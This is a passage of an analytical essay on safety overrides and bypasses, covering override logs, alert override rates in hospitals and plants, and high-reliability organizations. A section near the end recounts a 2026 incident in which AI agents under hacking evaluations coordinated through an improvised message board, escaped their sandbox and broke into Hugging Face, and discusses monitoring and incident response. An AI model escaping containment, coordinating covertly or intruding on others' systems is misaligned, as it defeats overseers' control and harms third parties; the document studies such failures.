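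Content can be deleted without breaking the chain if the chain is built on a hash of the content, because the hash can be kept. But a hash of something short, such as a name, can reveal the content, because anyone with a staff list could hash each name until one matched. The designer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the name before hashing it, and erasing that value along with the name. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a separate legal question.

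A manager could also use a privacy request as a pretext to erase the record of an override. The log should therefore record each erasure as a new entry, with the name of the person who ordered it. Crosby and Wallach's design goes further by letting the log's keeper delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

A company can also collect less. Brömme proposes sending only hashes to the outside party and choosing events by risk, so that policy exceptions and human approvals might get an immediate checkpoint while routine messages wait for a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three.

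### Whether logging changes what people do

A log of overrides can push people towards bypasses that it doesn't record. Suppose an official override takes an employee 2 minutes, and a manager follows up one in ten with an hour of questions. Each override then takes 8 minutes of the employee's time on average. Suppose a bypass takes 1 minute and carries a 1 percent chance of a penalty the employee considers as bad as losing 5 hours. Each bypass is then equivalent to losing 4 minutes on average. On these invented figures, the employee does better by bypassing. If the manager questions only one override in a hundred, the average time for an override falls to 2.6 minutes, and the official override becomes the better choice.

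A company that treats every logged override as a suspected offense may end up with fewer logged overrides and more bypasses that the log doesn't record. Many employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey had hidden their use of AI, though the survey doesn't show that monitoring was the reason.

The case for logging also assumes that people will behave better if they know they can't hide what they did. The experiments on agent logs test whether an auditor can detect a false record, not whether logging deters an engineer from bypassing a safeguard.

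Some evidence from factories and offices suggests that making circumvention visible is not enough to stop it. Managers often knew about the defeated machine guards and the unapproved AI tools, and NASA kept a record of every waiver it signed. The problem in each case was that people with the authority to intervene had the information and let the practice continue, not that someone had altered a record.

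A company could test the effect of logging directly by introducing it in randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest. It would have to count bypasses without relying on the log, for example by monitoring network traffic to unapproved AI tools or running a plausibility check on machine switches. Otherwise, a team that had hidden its bypasses from the log would appear to have stopped them.

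## The case for tracking override rates

Individual entries in an override log usually give reasons that seemed good at the time, but counting them may show that overrides of the same block have doubled in a few months. Supporters of tracking override rates want companies to monitor these counts and investigate when they change, because waiting for an accident is too slow and too harmful.

### Why count overrides instead of accidents

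Safety managers distinguish lagging indicators, which record failures after they happen, from leading indicators, which change before accidents do. The number of accidents is a lagging indicator and a poor guide to risk where accidents are rare. Suppose a plant averages one serious accident every ten years, and its risk doubles. The chance of a year without an accident falls only from 90 to 82 percent, so the plant will probably have a clean record either way. But if its staff normally override 200 alarms a month and that number doubles, managers who track overrides would notice within weeks.

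HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) applies this reasoning to chemical plants. It recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for each important safeguard, an arrangement HSE calls "dual assurance". The leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing what the safeguard depends on, such as testing alarms on schedule. The lagging indicator comes from incidents in which the safeguard failed, even if nobody was hurt. Managers set a tolerance for the leading indicator and follow up when the figure falls outside it.

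The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) points out that an alarm that fails during a test counts as a leading indicator under HSE's definition but as a lagging one in one of HSE's own examples. Hopkins argues that the label hardly matters, as long as the event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate and concerns the right hazard. Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP relied on injury rates, which mostly reflect hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents. The refinery had also had several hundred leaks and other losses of containment in a year, which would have been a much better indicator.

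### Bypassed safety functions in process plants

A chemical plant may have a sensor and a valve that shut off the flow before a tank overflows. Engineers call this a safety function, and each time it has to act is a demand. Switching it off is a bypass, or an override if the plant has a procedure for authorizing that.

API RP 754, from the American Petroleum Institute, sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The top two count releases of dangerous material, the third counts demands on safety systems and similar near misses, and the fourth covers how well people carry out routine safety work. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires plants to control bypasses and to compare the actual number of demands with the number assumed in the design.

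A short calculation shows why both numbers matter. If *d* is the number of demands a year, *b* the share of time the safety function is switched off, and *q* the chance that it fails when switched on, the expected number of accidents a year is

*d* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*]

Suppose the designers assumed one demand every ten years and a 1 percent chance of failure.

| Situation | Demands per year | Time switched off | Expected accidents |
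|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.1 | 0% | One in 1,000 years |
| Staff switch it off now and then | 0.1 | 5% | One in 168 years |
| Demands are ten times as frequent | 1 | 0% | One in 100 years |
| Both | 1 | 5% | One in 17 years |

Switching the function off 5 percent of the time, about 18 days a year, makes an accident six times as likely. The formula assumes that demands are no more common while the function is off. They may well be more common then, because plants often switch safety functions off during start-up and maintenance, but staff may also take extra precautions at those times.

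### What a 90 percent override rate can mean

For an alarm that a person can dismiss, the override rate depends on how often the alarm is wrong as well as on how people respond. If *f* is the share of alarms that are false, the rate is

*f* × (share of false alarms overridden) + (1 − *f*) × (share of real warnings overridden)

Many combinations give the same total. The two invented safeguards below each raise 1,000 alarms a month, and people override 900 of them.

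| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 950 | 500 |
| False alarms overridden | 900 | 450 |
| Real warnings | 50 | 500 |
| Real warnings overridden | 0 | 450 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

The users of safeguard A heed every real warning and would complain only about the 950 interruptions. The users of safeguard B dismiss nine alarms in ten, whether or not the danger is real. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell whether the company has A and should improve the alarms, or has B and should find out why people ignore good ones.

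People may also dismiss an alarm and then follow its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode it 59.6 percent of the time and postponed it until the next visit 14.6 percent of the time. Yet in the randomized trial of the alert, 49.9 percent of patients whose doctors saw it received the recommended kind of order, compared with 34.6 percent of the others, and their blood pressure fell significantly more. Many doctors apparently took the advice but placed the order elsewhere in the software.

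An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. The alarms may be accurate and the users careful, or users may obey false alarms because they fear punishment for overriding, or they may have found a bypass that never triggers the alarm. An intensive care study described in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading a low rate can be. Staff overrode 97.1 percent of alerts about kidney function, and reviewers judged 87.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. Staff overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Reviewers judged just 14.3 percent of those overrides appropriate, though there were few to judge.

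With AI, "override" often means a reviewer rejecting what the system proposes, so a low rate is the worrying one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is a formality. The same doubt applies when a developer approves nearly everything a coding agent asks to do.

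### Override rates in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous combinations and high doses, and records what they do next. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) is the source of a much-quoted figure, that doctors override 49 to 96 percent of these warnings.

The two ends of the range come from different settings and kinds of alert. The table behind the range appears in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a doctoral thesis that includes the review. The low end, 49 percent, is for definite allergies at one Boston hospital, where the override rate rose to 73 percent over five years. The high end, 96 percent, is for drug interactions of medium severity in primary care. The range leaves out lower figures in the same table, including 27 percent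 for serious overdoses at one hospital and 35 percent for drug interactions in a Montreal study. The review's text discusses these exceptions, but its abstract doesn't mention them.

Poly and colleagues found a similar spread, 46.2 to 96.2 percent, in 23 studies published up to 2019. Their tables also need checking against the originals, because one primary care study appears at 53.4 percent in one table and 60 percent in another. That study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reports that doctors accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts, so the correct override rate is 60 percent.

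Recent override rates also vary between alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven kinds produced nearly half of all overrides. For eight of these, the override rate stayed between 86 and 99 percent, compared with an average of about 75 percent for the remaining alerts. One alert, which staff overrode 98 percent of the time, prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on old entries in a patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. Staff were mostly dismissing a badly designed alert, but a nurse used to dismissing it may also do so when a patient is in danger.

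At two Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients and 38 for every 100 ordered for outpatients. An override rate alone would not show that difference in burden, so it needs to be reported with the number of alerts per drug ordered.

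### Measures that tell the cases apart

The most direct way to tell safeguard A from safeguard B is to check whether each override was justified. Hospitals do this by having pharmacists or doctors compare a sample of overrides with patients' charts and agreed criteria. Across the studies covered by Poly and colleagues, reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate, and between 0 and 95 percent for drug interactions. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with one another, but the criteria differed from study to study, which probably explains part of the variation.

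*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2 percent of overrides were appropriate. This figure doesn't describe prescribers in general, because the researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors and other prescribers with the highest override rates. In the same study, some prescribers overrode an alert with a promise to monitor the patient. Grissinger (2015) reports in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* that even among the overrides reviewers considered appropriate, only 35.5 percent of these promises led to the monitoring.

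Another measure is how long people take to decide. Someone who approves a forty-line command in one second can't have read it. But a quick response is weaker evidence of inattention when the alert is short or familiar. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described clicking alerts away automatically, "like whack-a-mole", but others found certain alerts useful even though they dismissed them quickly. The doctors also said their fatigue varied with the type of shift and the time of day, which is a reason to break the figures down by shift.

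Comparing override rates across people or departments can show whether a problem is general or local. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Staff overrode 37 percent of the alerts overall, but 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology. This gap may reflect differences between patients rather than carelessness among rheumatologists. Staff overrode 60 percent of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and only 4 percent when the patient hadn't, and rheumatologists probably see many patients who already take these drugs. A fair comparison would match similar patients first.

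A trend avoids some of these difficulties because it compares a group with its own past, but it still needs an explanation. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the alert and no recent change to it. Interviews with its users pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking at about that time. As Al Wahsh and colleagues observe, the executives' dashboards could show that a trend had changed but not why.

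### Planting known bad cases

Reviewing overrides takes expert time, and the experts may disagree about what was dangerous. A seeded test avoids both problems by inserting a case that the testers already know is bad. Airport security routinely does this with software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener doesn't know which images were altered, and is told after each test whether they caught the threat.

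Kasneci and Kasneci recommend the same measure for people who review AI output. With a coding agent, testers could plant a request to delete a database that looks real but holds nothing of value, so approving it does no harm. The detection rate is the number of planted actions reviewers refuse, divided by the number they see. Testers also have to count how often reviewers refuse harmless actions, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100 percent.

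A test with few planted actions gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers refuse 40 of 50 planted actions, the measured rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent. Planting cases also changes how reviewers work. People search less carefully for things they almost never find, so frequent tests may keep them alert. That is a benefit, but it makes the results weak evidence about reviewers who aren't tested. And if the planted cases are cruder than real ones, reviewers will learn to spot the tests.

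### When the rate becomes a target

Ordering staff to lower a 90 percent override rate can waste their time without preventing any harm. Van der Sijs notes that one group of researchers proposed a maximum of 40 percent but gave no reason for the figure. Applied to safeguard A, that limit would allow 400 overrides a month instead of 900. Since users already heed all 50 real warnings, they could meet the limit only by obeying 500 more false alarms.

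People could also meet a target for overrides without heeding more alerts. In the blood pressure trial, doctors had to give a reason for overriding the alert but not for choosing "remind me next visit". Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have used that button as a workaround. If a clinic set a target for overrides and didn't count postponements, more doctors would have a reason to press it. Operators could also meet the target by switching off the alerts that users override most. For safeguard B, that might remove real warnings along with false ones.

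This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to meet a target. The pressure is greater when money depends on the result. Hopkins notes that the Baker report, which followed the Texas City explosion, recommended including safety indicators in performance pay.

A target for override rates can even penalize an improvement. One study in van der Sijs's thesis added the level of seriousness to the text of drug alerts. Its title sums up the result as "better informed but increased overriding". Doctors who can see that a warning is minor have good reason to dismiss it. A company can avoid these problems by looking at the underlying cases when the rate is unusually high or low, and by rewarding managers for investigating instead of for the rate itself.

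### Whether override rates predict accidents

None of these hospital studies tests whether a rise in the override rate comes before a rise in harm. The closest evidence is from three studies, found by Van der Sijs, that measured how often patients suffered adverse events after an override. Adverse events followed 2.3 percent of overrides where the override rate was 57 percent, 6 percent where it was 80 percent, and 2.5 percent where it was 90 percent. Three studies of different alerts can't establish a trend, but these don't show harm rising steadily with the override rate.

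The quality of the overrides seems to matter more than their rate. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an intensive care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts that identified 7 adverse drug events. These events were more likely when the override was a mistake. Poly and colleagues count five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased harm, but one is doubtful because van der Sijs reports that none of the adverse events in it was preventable.

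People may be bypassing a safeguard even if its override rate is low. Smart infusion pumps check a nurse's settings against a library of safe doses, but a nurse can often run the pump without the library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, a 2026 comparison of hospitals, found no significant correlation between how often staff overrode the pumps' alerts and how consistently they used the library.

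IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, says that leading indicators in general are "not predictive of the future". To test whether override rates are an exception, researchers would need to follow many hospitals or companies for years and compare each one's rate with its later accidents. They would also have to account for changes in the alerts, since a new batch of false alarms would raise the rate without making anyone less safe.

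### Measures for an AI deployment

Until such a study exists, a company can use the override rate together with measures that help explain it. Suppose a rule blocks its coding agents from taking risky actions, and a developer can override the block by giving a reason. The figures below are invented and cover one month.

| Measure | Count | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands on the safeguard | 2,000 blocked actions | 200,000 attempted actions | 1% |
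| Override rate | 1,200 overrides | 2,000 blocked actions | 60% |
| Unjustified overrides | 30 | 200 overrides chosen at random | 15% |
| Needless stops | 60 harmless actions | 100 abandoned actions chosen at random | 60% |
| Very fast overrides | 480 within two seconds | 1,200 overrides | 40% |
| Seeded tests | 40 planted actions refused | 50 planted actions | 80% |
| Time with the safeguard off | 600 agent-hours | 12,000 agent-hours | 5% |
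| Missing records | 8 actions absent from the log | 4,000 actions in an independent record | 0.2% |

The company can use the two random samples to estimate how many blocked actions were dangerous and how often developers heeded the real warnings, neither of which the override rate alone shows. If 15 percent of the 1,200 overrides were unjustified, developers let about 180 dangerous actions through. They abandoned the other 800 blocked actions, of which 40 percent, or 320, were dangerous. The rule therefore blocked about 500 dangerous actions and 1,500 harmless ones, and developers heeded 64 percent of the real warnings. These estimates are rough because both samples are small.

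Developers did better on the planted actions, refusing 80 percent of them. The gap may be due to chance, or the planted actions may have been too easy to recognize. The company should also break the figures down by team, shift and type of task, because an overall average can hide one team that overrides everything.

During the 600 hours with the safeguard off, the rule blocked nothing, so nobody could override it. If the override rate falls next month while the safeguard is off for more hours, developers have probably stopped using it, and the company should find out what it was keeping them from doing.

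## The case that organizations matter more than devices

A company that tracks its override rate still needs someone to act when the figure looks wrong. Other safeguards also depend on people to repair the interlock, turn down a colleague's change, read the log and switch the alarm back on. Supporters of the organizational view think these habits matter more than the choice of device, because an organization that lacks them will neglect or disable whatever it installs.

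The evidence comes from places where dangerous work usually goes well. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts how three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying power grids, air traffic control and aircraft carriers in 1984. They were political scientist Todd La Porte, who had flown for the US Marines, psychologist Karlene Roberts and physicist Gene Rochlin.

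### Who may stop the flight deck

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy carriers, where crews of mostly young sailors land jets on a moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. The formal hierarchy is steep, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't penalize a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. A sailor who has doubts about a landing therefore risks little by stopping it.

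The crew also check one another constantly. A landing jet catches a cable attached to the arresting gear, and if the gear is set for the wrong weight, it can tear off the jet's hook or let the jet roll into the sea. Four separate teams in different compartments set the gear's four engines by hand, while as many as a dozen people listen in. By April 1987, aircraft had landed this way on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew estimate that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

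Rochlin and colleagues expected the constant turnover to do harm, but concluded that it also helped. New officers question established routines, and veteran petty officers have to defend them. This partly protects against normalization of deviance, because a newcomer hasn't yet learned to see last year's shortcut as normal. The protection depends on training time. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

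The Navy lost 776 aircraft to accidents in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Some of that improvement came from devices, since the Navy adopted angled flight decks and better landing aids after the Second World War. The totals also don't account for how much the Navy flew in each year.

### Five principles for an override at 2 a.m.

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) distill this research into five principles, which they illustrate with a wildfire. On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew began a planned burn of 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. The fire escaped the next day, and strong winds then drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The damage came to $1 billion.

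The principles also apply to the engineer in the earlier logging example, who overrode a block at 2:14 a.m. and deleted 41,200 old invoices because a disk was almost full. Many companies would take no further action because payments continued.

*Preoccupation with failure* means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of wider trouble. At Bandelier, the crew couldn't put out the inner edge of the first strip they burned. This was a sign that the fire was more active than planned, but they let the edge burn. After the invoice override, someone should ask the next morning why the disk filled up and why nobody noticed sooner, even though no harm followed.

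*Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting convenient labels. The man in charge of the burn had rated its difficulty on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, so its rating came out as low-to-moderate instead of moderate-to-high. "Disk full" may be similarly misleading. If people gave the same reason for three earlier overrides, a reviewer should check whether the overrides had the same cause. Weick and Sutcliffe observe that reliable organizations worry when an event looks familiar, because the resemblance may hide an important difference.

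*Sensitivity to operations* means knowing what is happening where people do the work. On the morning after the burn began, a dispatcher refused to send a fresh crew until the fire had officially escaped, although the crew already there wanted help to keep it from escaping. The managers responsible for the block on deletions should know what it is like to work with at 2 a.m., whether anyone was available to approve an exception, and which other safeguards were off that night.

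*Commitment to resilience* means expecting errors and trying to keep them small. The firefighters who stayed at Bandelier had been working for nearly thirty hours when relief arrived, and had no reserves left for a setback. Before a company allows an override like the engineer's, it should have a tested backup of the invoices, a rested colleague on call, and a fixed time for turning the block back on.

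*Deference to expertise* gives the decision to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. At 3 a.m. the dispatcher told the man running the burn to wait four hours for a supervisor. On this principle, whoever best understands the billing database should decide about the invoices, even if a more senior manager is awake. Deference can also go too far. Weick and Sutcliffe suggest that some of the crew may have watched the fire less closely because a legendary firefighter was there.

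The fire illustrates the principles but doesn't test them, because Weick and Sutcliffe already knew how it ended when they looked for warning signs. A crew whose burn stayed within its lines might have made many of the same mistakes.

### Accidents that good habits may not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed what became known as normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if problems spread through it before anyone has time to understand them. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, however disciplined the organization and careful its staff, and that extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding complexity.

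*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) finds that Perrow's predictions about which systems are prone to accidents fit the record badly. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing among the simpler, more loosely coupled ones, but refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed, which would make the theory circular.

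Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. A company could allow similar time with an AI agent by letting it work on a copy of a database and applying its changes to the original an hour later. Engineers can therefore treat Perrow's theory as a reason to redesign a system, although he saw it as a reason to expect disaster.

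*The Limits of Safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, compares the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. Sagan found alarming incidents behind an apparently excellent safety record. An unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft. During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that an attack had begun. Cover-ups and internal politics limited what the military learned from such events.

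Believers in reliable organizations can reply that none of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion. As Leveson and colleagues point out, a near miss may show either luck or working defenses. It would help to know how many barriers remained each time, since the system was working if the first of five barriers stopped an error, but it was probably luck if only the fifth did. Sagan's conclusion was more measured than his stories suggest. In a passage that *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, he grants that the military did better than anyone should have expected, and blames the "inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

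The cover-ups are a more serious problem for the five principles, because people can't be preoccupied with failures they never hear about. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* lists limited access to information among the obstacles to practicing preoccupation with failure.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan challenged the habit of adding more people to a safeguard. He argued that more guards could make nuclear plants less secure, although experts had told Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the plants needed more. Guards may rely on one another to stay alert, much as paired reviewers do, and each new guard is another person thieves could recruit.

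Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that a plant should think carefully about numbers, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. A plant has 20 guards, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of helping thieves. It also has a 1 percent annual chance of an attack from outside, which would succeed 30 percent of the time. Doubling the guards cuts that success rate to 10 percent but raises the chance of a traitor from about 1 to 2 percent a year. The total annual risk of theft then falls from 0.35 to 0.2 percent if one traitor in twenty succeeds, but rises from 0.8 to 1.1 percent if one in two does.

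### Whether other organizations can copy a carrier

Leveson and colleagues argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its designers specified, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, they produced a brief, expected signal. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. People can cause the same kind of accident by following procedures that nobody has considered together. For example, two teams might each have permission to switch off one of two alarms for maintenance, and do so on the same night.

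The Berkeley researchers also chose organizations with good records. Without a comparison group, they couldn't know whether other organizations with the same habits had failed. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original studies covered units of larger organizations and that these units weren't necessarily typical of the whole.

The organizations they picked had unusual advantages. La Porte and Consolini (1991), whom Leveson and colleagues quote, wrote that people in high-reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and work with relatively stable technology. A peacetime carrier can also cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Before the Columbia accident, by contrast, NASA's shuttle staff received screensavers that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline. An AI developer that releases a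 new model every few months, and can't fully predict how it will behave, is more like NASA than like the carrier.

Even the sailor's power to stop the flight deck is limited. Leveson and colleagues note that junior crew may call off a landing, which moves the aircraft to a safer state, but can't order a doubtful landing to go ahead. Calling off a landing is safer there because the sky around a carrier is mostly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly close to another plane taking off from a crossing runway. A company therefore has to make sure that stopping is safe before it gives every employee a stop button.

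Resilience engineers such as Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to treating departures from procedure mainly as a threat. In their view, the constant small adjustments that Rasmussen described are also why work usually goes well. An organization that eliminates every workaround may lose the skill it would need in an emergency. Weick and Sutcliffe partly agree, since they count improvised workarounds as a form of resilience.

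It is hard to know which departures to allow. Operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident and sometimes caused one, and Leveson and colleagues say that the information needed to tell the cases apart usually arrives too late. Practice on the carriers suggests a partial answer, which is to let anyone depart from a procedure in order to stop, but to require more evidence or a second opinion from someone who wants to keep going. This won't help where stopping is dangerous, as it can be during surgery.

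### OpenAI's evaluations in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff had decided how to run the tests and whether to stop them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes those decisions.

The tests measured how well models could hack. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, including filters that block risky hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI made this override openly and for a sensible reason, but it made safety depend more heavily on the sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

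| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | During earlier training runs, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed late on 4 July after heavy agent activity. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and took it offline |
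| 5–6 July | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to its maker |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI noticing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the evaluations, and they connected the activity to the breach |

The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Because METR was studying the agents, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what the staff knew and why they acted as they did.

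Some of that account resembles the shuttle program. Warning signs appeared for at least six weeks without causing serious harm, and work continued. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know of its existence and importance on 6 July. Cheating by models was also a familiar problem at the company, which may have made this instance look less unusual than it was.

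But the evidence for normalization of deviance is weak. NASA's engineers had come to expect O-ring damage, whereas different people at OpenAI seem to have seen different pieces of the problem. Responders took the service down on 5 July, the same day they understood that they had a serious compromise. A group that considered such behavior normal would have had little reason to do so.

The decision of 27 June looks more like an ordinary mistake under uncertainty. The agents' job was to hack, so some suspicious network activity was expected, and the staff on call had to judge how much was too much. It was still a poor decision by the carriers' standard, because stopping the run would have delayed a test and endangered nobody. The Navy lets even its most junior sailor call a halt in that situation.

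Resuming on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff knew that the service had been under someone else's control. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents still had the same kind of task and the same reasons to look for a way out when they went back on the internet on 8 July. Weick and Sutcliffe would probably call this a simplification, because staff treated a problem with the agents' behavior as a flaw in one piece of software. OpenAI's account doesn't include records of what staff discussed on 27 June and 7 July, or of how they had handled earlier alerts, which would show whether either decision reflected a habit.

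OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. Its plan to prevent a repeat covers containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response. The first three rely mostly on technical measures, such as two independent layers of network isolation for sandboxes and automated monitors that check the models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is useful, but an alert also went off on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it and let the run continue.

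The changes to incident response address that gap more directly. OpenAI is defining which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause work or approve a restart. After a severe alert, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the activity continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

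The rule will be easier to keep if most severe alerts are real. If nineteen in twenty are false, staff will be tempted to declare the twentieth false too, and the 30-minute limit adds to the pressure. OpenAI could check for this by tracking how often staff dismiss alerts and having someone else review a sample.

### Why a safety culture is hard to install

OpenAI's plan responds to one incident. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers have failed to learn from a century of industrial disasters. They list six "unlearned lessons": organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility down to its operators.

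In some of their cases, an organization gets around a safeguard without anyone touching a device. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A senior executive at Meta named her conference room "Only Good News". Kroll and colleagues write that safety reviewers in AI companies often can't veto a release, and that a "human in the loop" may be there mainly to take the blame.

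These examples make the claim plausible but don't show how common the problem is. Kroll and colleagues picked well-known failures and didn't count how many AI developers give their reviewers a veto. The OpenAI incident fits some parts of their list better than others. Knowledge of the risk was scattered, as it was at NASA, and a sandbox that staff considered secure failed because of a service connected to it. The company's account contains no sign that managers suppressed bad news. Restarting two days after finding a serious compromise is consistent with a culture of rushing, though OpenAI doesn't say what pressure its staff were under.

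Kroll and colleagues also warn that a company cannot acquire the culture of a high-reliability organization simply by adopting its habits. In experiments, people assigned to argue against a group's plan had little effect when the others knew it was an exercise. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Even then, permission to raise a concern may change nothing unless the organization has agreed in advance to treat that concern as decisive.

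OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the Navy's rule for its flight decks are both advance agreements of this kind. The Navy's rule works partly because sailors have seen what happens to a colleague who stops a landing for no good reason. OpenAI's staff will likewise learn from what happens to the first person who pauses an expensive training run over a false alarm.

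## Should some safeguards be impossible to override?

The Navy and OpenAI both try to make it easy for staff to stop dangerous work, but designers disagree about how easy it should be to continue after a safeguard stops work. Some want certain blocks to have no override, because they expect most overrides to be mistakes or shortcuts. Others want an override on nearly every block, because they expect a few overrides to be necessary and doubt any designer can foresee which ones.

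Both expectations can be right about the same safeguard. If 95 of 100 overrides are careless and the other 5 get a patient an urgent drug, whether to allow overrides also depends on how much harm would come from allowing the careless ones and from blocking the urgent ones. Some hospital prescribing software blocks dangerous orders, while the barcode scanners that nurses use at the bedside generally let them continue after giving a reason.

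### A block on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but it can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Doctors override most drug warnings, often rightly. But according to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania considered this interaction one of the very few known to matter. That made the combination a good candidate for a block rather than another warning.

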